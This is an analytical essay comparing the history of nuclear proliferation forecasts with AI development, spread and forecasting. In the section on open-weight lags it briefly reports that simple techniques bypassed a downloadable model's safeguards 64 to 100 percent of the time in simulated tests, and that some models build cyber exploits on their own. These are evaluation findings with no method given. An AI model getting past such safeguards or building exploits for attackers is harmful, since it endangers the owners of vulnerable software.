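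Hymans thinks nuclear weapons have spread slowly mainly because leaders shy away from the decision to build them. The bomb is useless for nearly all military purposes, and a government that seeks one now looks paranoid. The Indian test of 1974, the exposure of Israel's arsenal in 1986, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the later North Korean tests all gave other states a reason to reconsider, but no rush followed. This account is persuasive as a description but less satisfying as a causal explanation, because treaties, security guarantees and the fear of attack all work partly by making leaders want the bomb less.

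### Why one rate does not fit

Nine states have acquired nuclear weapons in the 81 years since the United States did, an average of one every nine years. The simplest forecast assumes that states acquire them independently of one another and at a constant rate. In October 2006, a forecaster using this model would have counted nine new nuclear states in 61 years and expected three more by now. There have been none, which has a probability of e⁻³, or about 5 percent, under the model. The probability is about 8 percent if North Korea is counted from 2009 instead of 2006. These probabilities are low, but not low enough to rule the model out.

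The dates when programmes began are stronger evidence against a constant rate. Hymans's list has seven starts in the 28 years to 1969, nine in the next 16 years, and one in the 41 years since. If the 17 starts had been spread evenly, about eight would have fallen in that last period. Some secret programmes may still be undiscovered, as Syria's was for six years, but there would have to be many of them to make up the difference.

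The total therefore obscures two changes at different times. From 1970 to 1985, many states tried to acquire nuclear weapons and most failed, and after that almost none tried. If states continue to start weapons programs at a rate of one every 41 years and three in ten succeed, a new possessor will appear about once every 140 years, compared with once every nine years at the long-run average rate. The lower rate depends heavily on a single program start, and relying on it means assuming that whatever has suppressed demand since the 1980s will last.

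States' decisions to build nuclear weapons are also not independent of one another. *nuclearWeaponStates* links China's decision to a confrontation over Taiwan in 1954 and 1955, India's to its defeat by China in 1962, and Pakistan's to its defeat by India in 1971. One state's bomb or a lost war can lead to the next programme, so programme starts tend to cluster, and a period without any is weaker evidence about the future than it would be if they were independent.

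### Iran at the end of 2026

Iran could end the present quiet period, and its programme is also the hardest to classify. Hymans's starting date of 1985 would make it 41 years old. But the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran denies ever having had a weapons programme, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Western governments believe it had an organised one only until 2003. If they are right, the programme ended after 18 years without a bomb, and what remains is an unusually advanced latent capability.

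The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, and most of the work of reaching that level is done by the time uranium reaches 60 percent. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from the stockpile if it enriched the uranium further. Inspectors should check such material every month, but the agency can no longer say how much there is or where it is.

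The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A memorandum signed on 18 June ended the war, but the 60 days it allowed for a final agreement ran out in August. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), President Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, and told his vice president to turn to domestic matters. The next day, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where it believes Iran stores enriched uranium.

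In Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026), Iran's top security official says that the country has not decided whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He says it still honours Khamenei's religious ban on nuclear weapons, but that "we do not know what will happen in the future". *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R, Gulf News, 2026) reports that in November a former adviser to the supreme leader suggested enriching uranium to 90 percent for propulsion systems. It also reports that there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to advance towards a weapon.

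The attacks destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's known enrichment plants, so Iran would probably need longer to build a bomb. They also gave its leaders a stronger motive to build one and left outsiders knowing less about the programme, which makes any estimate of that time harder to check. If Iran did build a bomb soon, four of the ten later programmes would have succeeded. Counting Iran's programme from 1985, the average time for the successful ones would rise from 17 years to 23.

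## How accurate forecasts of nuclear spread turned out to be

Forecasters have usually expected many more nuclear states than the ten that have existed. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveys six decades of their forecasts, using declassified American intelligence and English-language research. Much of the official record consists of National Intelligence Estimates, joint assessments by the US intelligence agencies. The table compares some of the forecasts in the survey with what happened.

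| Forecast | What the forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence estimate, 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden could build a bomb within ten years | France did |
| National Planning Association, 1960 | Twelve countries could make plutonium bombs within five years | France and China had bombs by 1965, and India later |
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, February 1963 | At least eight new nuclear states might appear within a decade | China did, and probably Israel |
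| President Kennedy, March 1963 | There could be 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | There were eight at most |
| Intelligence estimate, 1966 | Only India was in a position to go nuclear in the next several years | India tested in 1974 |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | There could be 32 nuclear states by 1995 | There were eight |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), 1975 | Ten more countries had the potential and the incentive | Pakistan and South Africa built bombs |

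Yusuf takes Kennedy to have meant 15 to 25 new nuclear states, which would make the warning even less accurate, since only about four appeared between 1963 and the end of the 1970s. But Kennedy was describing a possibility, and the fact that it didn't happen doesn't prove that it couldn't have. McNamara had been more careful a month earlier. While Kennedy gave the public only a number, McNamara named eight countries and rated how much each wanted the bomb, with China high, Israel moderate to high, West Germany moderate, and the others low or unclear. China and Israel were the first of the eight to get it.

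Beaton's forecast was the most extreme. He named 24 countries that might acquire the bomb between 1975 and 1995, and only Pakistan and South Africa did. The world had nine nuclear powers in 2009, and Yusuf calculates that it would have had at least 19 if every country that was ever a leading suspect had built a bomb. Forecasters were most clearly wrong about Sweden, Japan and West Germany. In 1960 American analysts thought Sweden could have a bomb in seven or eight years and West Germany in six to eight.

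Yusuf credits the forecasters with listing every state that acquired the bomb. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because a long enough list will include every such state. Even so, the CIA's list of ten suspects in 1975 did not include Iraq or North Korea.

A few forecasters did much better. Michael Krepon's *Predicting Proliferation* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) singles out George Quester, who suggested in 1973 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty might keep most of the world from getting nuclear weapons, and Lewis Dunn, who argued in 1982 that sensible policies could keep the spread slow and limited. But Krepon picked them with hindsight, and some of the dozens or hundreds of forecasts that Yusuf mentions were bound to be right.

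### Late warnings and hidden programmes

Forecasters predicted too many nuclear states, but they predicted some dates too early and others too late. In 1948 American intelligence estimated that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953 and the earliest possible date was mid-1950. Analysts repeated this estimate in a report circulated five days before the Soviet test of August 1949. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years, and President Truman thought it would never succeed.

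Forecasts of China's first nuclear test became less accurate before they improved. In 1960 analysts correctly expected a test between 1962 and 1964. In 1962 they thought it might come several years after 1963, because the Soviet Union had cut back its help. In 1963 they again expected an early test, but of a plutonium device, because they thought China would not have enough enriched uranium until 1966 at the earliest. China tested a uranium device in October 1964. The forecast for India was too early, as analysts expected a test in 1967 and India did not test until 1974.

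Secret programmes caused the worst surprises. South Africa was on McNamara's list in 1963 and the CIA's in 1975, yet it kept a small arsenal hidden for about a decade. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, adds that its disarmament was also a surprise. President de Klerk announced in 1993 that the weapons were gone, but intelligence agencies remained suspicious long after inspectors had finished their work. Outsiders missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991, then in 2003 expected to find weapons that did not exist. Some experts then suggested that Iraq had moved them to Syria. Pelopidas thinks such cases distort memory, because experts remember the states that unexpectedly sought a bomb and forget the larger number that unexpectedly did not.

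### Why forecasters expected too many nuclear states

Yusuf mainly argues that forecasters confused the ability to build a bomb with the wish to have one. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had resisted the temptation. But Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and had chosen not to, by Beaton's own account in a 1962 book with John Maddox. Ability is also easier to measure than the wish for a bomb. The National Planning Association's study, the only one in the survey with an explicit method, relied on indices of technological and industrial capability.

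This criticism is partly unfair to the intelligence agencies. Their 1957 estimate described Canada as the least inclined to build a bomb of the three leading candidates, and the 1960 estimate listed seven more countries that could build one but showed no interest. Some of the apparent over-prediction arose because politicians and later readers took "could" to mean "will".

A second explanation is that analysts had more to fear from missing a threat than from raising a false alarm. In a chapter of the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, Raymond Garthoff describes how analysts of Soviet forces tended towards the worst plausible case. They believed that an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only lead the country to spend too much on defence. In 1957 they projected up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but there were four. Garthoff was writing about Soviet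 forces, so applying his point to the spread of nuclear weapons is an inference. It also can't fully explain the pessimism, since Yusuf finds that independent experts were more pessimistic than the agencies, although nobody would have blamed them for a surprise attack.

Forecasters also assumed that each new nuclear state would set off others. In 1977 Dunn and William Overholt sketched several such chains, including one from India through Pakistan and Iran to much of the Middle East, and possibly to Brazil and Argentina. Only the link from India to Pakistan produced a new nuclear state. Pelopidas blames this assumption on the word "proliferation", a biological term for the multiplication of cells, which encourages people to think of the bomb as reproducing by itself. Egypt is his best counterexample to the idea that fear of a neighbour's bomb reliably leads a state to build its own. It began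 a military nuclear programme in the 1950s and dropped it around the start of the 1970s, even though by then it had lost a war to Israel, knew more about the Israeli bomb programme, and had no firm Soviet guarantee.

Forecasters assumed that one country getting nuclear weapons would lead others to get them, which helps explain why forecasts jumped after dramatic events. American intelligence named one likely new nuclear state in 1966 and ten in 1975, a year after India's nuclear test.

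### Whether the warnings prevented what they predicted

One defence of the forecasters is that their warnings about the spread of the bomb led to treaties, security guarantees and pressure on would-be builders, which then made the forecasts wrong. Pelopidas calls such a warning a "self-denying prophecy". Yusuf thinks that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson may well have pursued arms control in response to intelligence analysts, who had been arguing since the late 1950s that agreements could slow the spread. McNamara evidently thought that policy could change the outcome, since he titled his memorandum "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement".

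This defence could excuse any failed warning, so it needs its own evidence. If a warning helped prevent the outcome it predicted, the country must have been heading for a bomb when the forecaster wrote, which its archives might confirm. Someone must also have acted because of the warning, and the country must have changed course afterwards. Similar countries that nobody protected or pressured should have gone ahead with a bomb more often.

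South Korea comes closest to meeting these conditions. It was on the CIA's list in 1975, had a real weapons programme, and gave it up in 1978 under American pressure, although this sequence doesn't prove that the forecast caused the pressure. According to Yusuf, most of the other suspected countries never began a weapons programme, so they don't meet the conditions.

A defender of the forecasts could reply that American protection kept these countries from starting weapons programs. The 1960 estimate did predict that European countries would hold back as long as they trusted American guarantees. But NATO dates from 1949, so forecasts made in 1957 and later can't have created those guarantees, though they may have helped preserve them. Protection also doesn't fully explain which countries built bombs, since Britain and France did so despite a guarantee and Egypt gave up without one.

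The forecasts made after 1970 also weaken the defence. If Beaton was wrong in 1966 only because he couldn't foresee the Non-Proliferation Treaty, later forecasters who knew about it should have done much better. But of the ten countries the CIA listed five years after the treaty came into force, eight never got a bomb. Later policies may have stopped one or two of them, but that is far too few to explain the difference between eight nuclear states and 32.

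Forecasters could make this dispute easier to settle by giving two probabilities, one if governments adopt the policy they recommend and one if governments do nothing. Readers could then compare the forecast for the policy governments chose with what happened.

### A scored test over 25 years

Lists of countries that might acquire nuclear weapons are hard to score because they rarely include probabilities. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, analyses a small set of forecasts that did. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected these forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, as a sideline to a larger study of expert judgement. Each person estimated how likely 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, so the last forecasts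 came due in 2022. A declaration counted only if the country had carried out at least one verifiable test. By their own description, 15 of the 47 forecasters were specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread, and the others were well-educated generalists. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, on which nine of them were specialists.

Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

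| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows show the score from assigning every candidate a probability equal to the event's observed frequency. This is a demanding benchmark because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

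Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent to declarations that happened and 9 percent to those that didn't. The generalists gave 52 and 13 percent. The specialists were also less prone to false alarms. When they put the chance of a declaration above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the generalists. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger, since a greater danger makes their field more important. The forecasters as a whole were somewhat too pessimistic at 25 years. Their average forecast was about 6 percentage points above the true frequency of 12 percent.

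Specialists had no such advantage in forecasting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has no comparable account of what makes borders move. They think a few questions would reproduce most of the specialists' nuclear forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could make it stop. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that many states could build the bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and added that "India and Pakistan are on the edge of declaring". Yusuf is therefore wrong that nobody foresaw India's 1998 tests. In 1997 the specialists put the chance that Pakistan would declare itself a nuclear power within five years at 58 percent, and the generalists put it at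 38 percent.

The evidence for the specialists' skill is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. The 42 country questions at three time horizons make 126 items, but only ten had a positive outcome. All ten came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, including five from Pakistan. The main significance test treats the 126 items as independent, which overstates the strength of the result. India and Pakistan also had the bomb, or nearly had it, well before they declared it, so the forecasters were largely predicting when governments would disclose what they had. South Africa counts as never having gone nuclear, even though it had a secret arsenal when the first group made its forecasts.

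Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The researchers had chosen events that change slowly, and the period was fairly calm. To check whether the result depended on luck, they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, and the specialists' advantage grew slightly. When they also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as having acquired it, the advantage shrank slightly but remained.

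This is reasonable evidence that specialists can identify the most likely new owners of a dangerous technology years ahead, but they have a poor record of predicting how many there will be. The slow pace of past spread has been a better guide to the total than lists of capable countries. Yusuf relied on that pace in 2009 when he suggested that the nuclear world of 2020 could resemble that of 2009, and no new nuclear state appeared in between.

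Beaton's total was four times too high, but the intelligence estimate of the same year was about right in naming only India, and the Soviet bomb came sooner than the official forecast. Dividing every new warning by four would therefore be a mistake. All these forecasters were also predicting the spread of an existing weapon among countries they could list, so their record offers little guidance on when someone will first build a new technology or whether it will work.

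## Whether AI follows the nuclear pattern of development and spread

The bomb took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to the Trinity test, and the Soviet Union caught up four years later. A forecast for AI based on the first period needs a similar starting discovery and a recognisable finish, but AI has several possible starting points and no agreed finish. Using the Soviet lag also requires a bottleneck, something scarce that rivals must obtain before they can catch up. Enriched uranium or plutonium was the bottleneck for the bomb, whereas rivals can partly get around the one for AI.

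### Where an AI clock would start

Any of three events could reasonably be AI's counterpart to the discovery of fission. In September 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which persuaded many researchers that large networks trained on graphics chips worked. In June 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table adds three intervals from nuclear history to each date.

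| AI starting point | Plus 2 years 10 months (Groves to Trinity) | Plus 6 years 7 months (fission to Trinity) | Plus 11 years 10 months (Szilard's idea to Trinity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | July 2015 | April 2019 | July 2024 |
| Transformer, June 2017 | April 2020 | January 2024 | April 2029 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | September 2025 | June 2029 | September 2034 |

Six of the nine dates have passed, and AI could not do most economically valuable work on any of them. Dropping the expired dates guarantees a forecast a few years ahead, whatever happens. A forecaster in 2018 could have counted from AlexNet and got 2019, one in 2023 could have counted from the transformer and got 2024, and one today can count from ChatGPT and get 2029.

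AlexNet, the transformer and ChatGPT don't much resemble the discovery of fission. Within fourteen months of Hahn's discovery, Frisch and Peierls had roughly estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. Nobody could calculate from AlexNet or the transformer how much computing power a machine with general human abilities would need. ChatGPT is closer to Hiroshima, since it introduced no new principle but showed everyone that the technology worked. Ord compares a government deciding whether to fund an unproven bomb to a bidder in an auction where the losers also pay. If the government commits too little, it loses the money and gets no weapon. Proof that a bomb is feasible removes much of that risk, so governments then spend money on building one.

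The best argument for keeping a nuclear interval is that AI now needs more work of a known kind rather than new insights. Both the fission bomb and the hydrogen bomb took just under three years from full commitment to a test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews his March 2025 prediction that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: larger initial training runs, further training by trial and error, giving models longer to work on an answer, and software that lets them act over many steps. All four have kept working so far. But Groves's engineers knew they needed kilograms of a particular metal, whereas AI developers have no such quantity to aim for. The six and a half years does not help predict when advanced AI will arrive, and it has already proved too short if counted from 2012 or 2017.

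### A finish without a test

A nuclear bomb does not work with half the plutonium it needs, so the Trinity test was a clear finish for the effort to build one. AI improves by degrees, and a less capable model is still useful. Neither of two common measures of AI progress has a point that corresponds to Trinity. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, the best score was 2 percent before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. According to Todd, it was 40 percent a year later and 94 percent by September 2026. The research group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80 percent success, this time horizon reached three hours in April 2026.

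The date when AI development counts as finished also depends on the field. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median estimate was that AI would solve a mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd thinks AI is arguably already beyond human level in mathematics, but he also notes that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared. Development therefore finished in 2026 if the endpoint is original mathematics, but it is still under way if the endpoint is a transformed economy, and nobody can say whether that is three years away or thirty.

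It does make sense to date the arrival of some narrower abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits (working methods of attacking software flaws) from start to finish on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from that month, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. The intervals between abilities like this one would be a better reference class for the next dangerous ability than the interval from the discovery of fission to the Trinity test.

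### Private money and the bomb's budget

Ord lists several ways in which AI differs from the bomb. The world is not on the brink of total war, AI is not itself a weapon, and its developers may be companies or open academic groups rather than national programmes. Commercial development changes the auction problem, because a firm whose AI falls short of general human ability can still sell it. The Manhattan Project had nothing to sell before July 1945, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's figures.

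Private funding also removes the need for a government to commit, the obstacle that most often stalled wartime bomb programmes, but it makes developers depend on investors and customers. The incentive to finish quickly is strong in both cases, but only a government at war can keep spending regardless of the return. Groves could spend whatever his deadline required, whereas an AI company whose sales stop growing may have to cut back just when further progress has become expensive.

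AI is a bigger effort than the atomic bomb was, relative to the size of the economy. Spending on the bomb peaked at about 0.4 percent of US GDP in 1944 and, according to Ord, totaled about 0.75 percent of one year's GDP. The same shares of 2025 US GDP, which was a little over $30 trillion, would be about $120 billion and $230 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta reported roughly $400 billion of capital investment that year, or about 1.3 percent of US GDP. Some of that money went to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and some was spent abroad, but even half of it would be a larger share of GDP than the bomb's peak.

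AI's larger budget does not mean that it will arrive faster than the bomb did. About two thirds of the Manhattan Project's money went on construction, and all of it served a single goal. AI companies also spend heavily on construction, but many of their data centres serve existing customers. The bomb's budget is too small to indicate what AI will cost, and it is not a reliable guide to how long AI will take. In defence of the comparison, spending as a share of GDP understates the wartime effort, because from September 1942 the bomb also had the government's top priority rating for scarce materials, which no private firm can buy.

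### Chips and fissile material

Many proposals for controlling AI treat advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Hatz describes one of them, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), share its benefits widely, and jointly withhold essential inputs such as chips from non-members.

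AI chips are partly comparable to enriched uranium, because both are physical goods that are very hard to make. But the early attempt to control nuclear materials is not encouraging. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Ord thinks this control could never have lasted long, because low-grade ore is too common. The shortage did slow the Soviet Union down, and the uranium it took from Germany brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The controls that lasted were on enrichment plants and reactors. The closest counterpart to these in AI is probably the small number of factories that make chips, rather than the millions of chips themselves.

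Unlike uranium, chips can also be used remotely. A company in China can train a model on chips in a Malaysian data centre. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief on a bill in Congress, points out that American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but did not clearly cover renting them through the cloud.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap by bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). Under the rule, as explained in the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company,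 in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

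The same rule removes the export category for model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. The category dated from a January 2025 rule that the government had already said it would not enforce. The nuclear comparison fails most clearly for weights. Every extra bomb needs more fissile material, and each bomb of the Hiroshima design took about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. A model is a file, and a second copy costs almost nothing. Unlike a spy who stole a finished bomb in 1945, someone who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as their chips allow.

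Running a copy is also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It estimates that one long run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. Chips limit who can train a new model and how many copies anyone can run, but they hardly limit who can use a model once its weights are released. AISI notes that developers can never withdraw the weights after releasing them.

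### Months instead of years

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 49 months after Trinity. Most published figures for lags in AI compare closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Epoch AI, a research group, does something similar with its own index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its analyst Barry, applies the approach to cyber ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on task length. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, some with public questions and some with private ones.

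| Comparison | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb behind American bomb | | 49 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open-weight model, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 |
| Amazon Ergo, best American open-weight model, December 2026 | Raschka | 6 |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Length of tasks completed | Mozilla | 4.4 |
| Cyber ability, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 |
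| Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6 to 7 |
| Tests with public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 |
| Tests with private questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 |

The longest AI lag in the table is about a fifth of the Soviet one. The AI figures also describe a more complete kind of spread, because the open-weight lags measure the time until anyone with suitable hardware can have the product itself, while the Soviet lag measures the time until a second country could build a bomb. No nuclear state has ever released anything comparable to open weights. The closest was the Smyth Report, an official American account of the bomb project published three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered isotope separation and reactors but left out implosion, and a reader still had to build the plants. The cyber jump of April 2026 is a better comparison for how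 long a second developer takes to catch up, and Anthropic and OpenAI made that jump in the same month.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, documents one case of spread in detail. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after Mythos Preview was announced, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that was also strong at building exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but Barry's index also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on cyber.

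The true lags are probably longer than the table suggests. Raschka warns that the leading labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models. The gap between scores on public and private questions suggests that familiar tests overstate the abilities of some open-weight models. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out, but CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. But even twice the longest lag in the table would be 20 months, less than half the Soviet lag.

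Calendar time is also a poor measure of a lead when the leading models keep improving. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can. It estimates that the length for open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, and if both rates held, the gap would close in about eleven months. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, instead argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "a state of perpetual catch-up". Past lags give little support to either view. AISI found that the gap on cyber had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, but Raschka's figures for general ability show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind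 in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026.

Four years is therefore much too long a lead to expect for AI. The best argument for a longer lead than today's is that current lags depend on choices that developers and governments could change. Leading labs could keep their best models to themselves, Chinese firms could stop publishing weights, and the new chip rule could deprive them of computing power. However, Hatz reports that Ord expects key ideas to leak even from a lab with the security of Los Alamos, which would keep rival teams close behind.

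The long-run average of one new nuclear state every nine years is an even worse guide. If Hymans is right, the bomb spread slowly mainly because few leaders wanted it, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy and demand for it is clear. The nuclear record may still help forecast how many developers can build the most capable models from scratch, as opposed to using them. Interconnects counted only four substantial providers of closed models in 2025. That number is small, like the number of nuclear states, but the reason is cost, which can fall.

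### Forecast errors in opposite directions

Most nuclear forecasters expected far more nuclear states than emerged, but recent evidence weighs against discounting bold AI forecasts for that reason. Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

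In August 2025 Todd himself forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. This was higher than most people's forecasts, but models passed it within months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme when it came out, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd thinks his early forecasts were too slow because progress had sped up in 2024 and he assumed it would fall partway back to the older trend.

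Forecasters got some things right. Epoch AI scored a survey about progress during 2025 and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, very close to the actual 40.7 percent. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cyber skills. The size of the error therefore depends a good deal on who was forecasting and what they were asked. According to Todd, most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

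Like these AI forecasters, nuclear forecasters underestimated how quickly a determined developer could get results. American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb about four years later than it came. It also overestimated the number of nuclear states, but that error was about how many countries would want the bomb, and the usual AI benchmarks measure nothing like that. The nuclear discount therefore gives no information about AI capabilities, and applying it would have made recent forecasts worse.

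The nuclear precedent may deserve more weight in forecasts of what people will do with AI capabilities. Todd's evidence covers only 18 months, while the worst nuclear forecasts looked decades ahead. An American who scored nuclear forecasts in early 1951, 18 months after the Soviet test, would also have concluded that experts had underestimated the pace of progress. Kennedy's warning of 15 to 25 nuclear states came 12 years later.

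## What eighty years without wartime use implies about the risk

By August 2026, nuclear weapons had not been used in war for 81 years. A forecaster can convert that record into an annual probability of use with simple arithmetic. Estimates usually range from about 0.5 to 2.5 percent a year, and most of the disagreement is about the assumptions behind the arithmetic.

### From no events to an annual probability

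Dividing zero uses by 81 years gives an annual risk of zero, which hardly anyone believes. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one to the number of events and two to the number of trials, here years. For 81 years without an event, it gives 1/83, or about 1.2 percent a year.

These additions come from assuming at the start that every annual probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible. A forecaster who applied the rule just after the bombing of Nagasaki, and ignored the two bombings, would have put the chance of nuclear use in the next year at 50 percent. The estimate would have fallen to 1/3 after one year without nuclear use and to 1/12 after ten. According to *A Natural Law of Succession*, Laplace applied the rule to 1,826,213 days of history on which the sun had risen, and put the chance that it would fail to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. His calculation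 leaves out what astronomers know, just as the nuclear estimate leaves out what historians know about governments and their weapons. Critics have argued that the rule gives unprecedented events too much probability in some cases and too little in others.

The Jeffreys prior, a different starting assumption, puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and near 100 percent. It gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6 percent a year. A forecaster can't tell from the record which starting assumption is better, and so has to accept a twofold difference between the estimates or use other evidence.

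We can calculate an upper bound on the annual risk without a starting assumption. If the annual probability of wartime use is p, the chance of 81 years in a row without it is (1 − p)⁸¹. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3.6 percent, so at any higher annual risk the record would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of years without use, which gives 3.7 percent. *Late-Night Thoughts About the Significance of a Small Count*, an article on counting particles, interprets a count of zero as a statement of belief. Someone who counts no events can be 90 percent confident that the expected number was below 2.3, or about 2.8 percent a year over 81 years.

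| Method | Calculation | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/82 | 0.6 percent |
| Rule of succession | 1/83 | 1.2 percent |
| Rule of succession, with 1945 as an event | 2/84 | 2.4 percent |
| 90 percent upper bound | 2.3/81 | 2.8 percent |
| 95 percent upper bound | 1 − 0.05^(1/81) | 3.6 percent |

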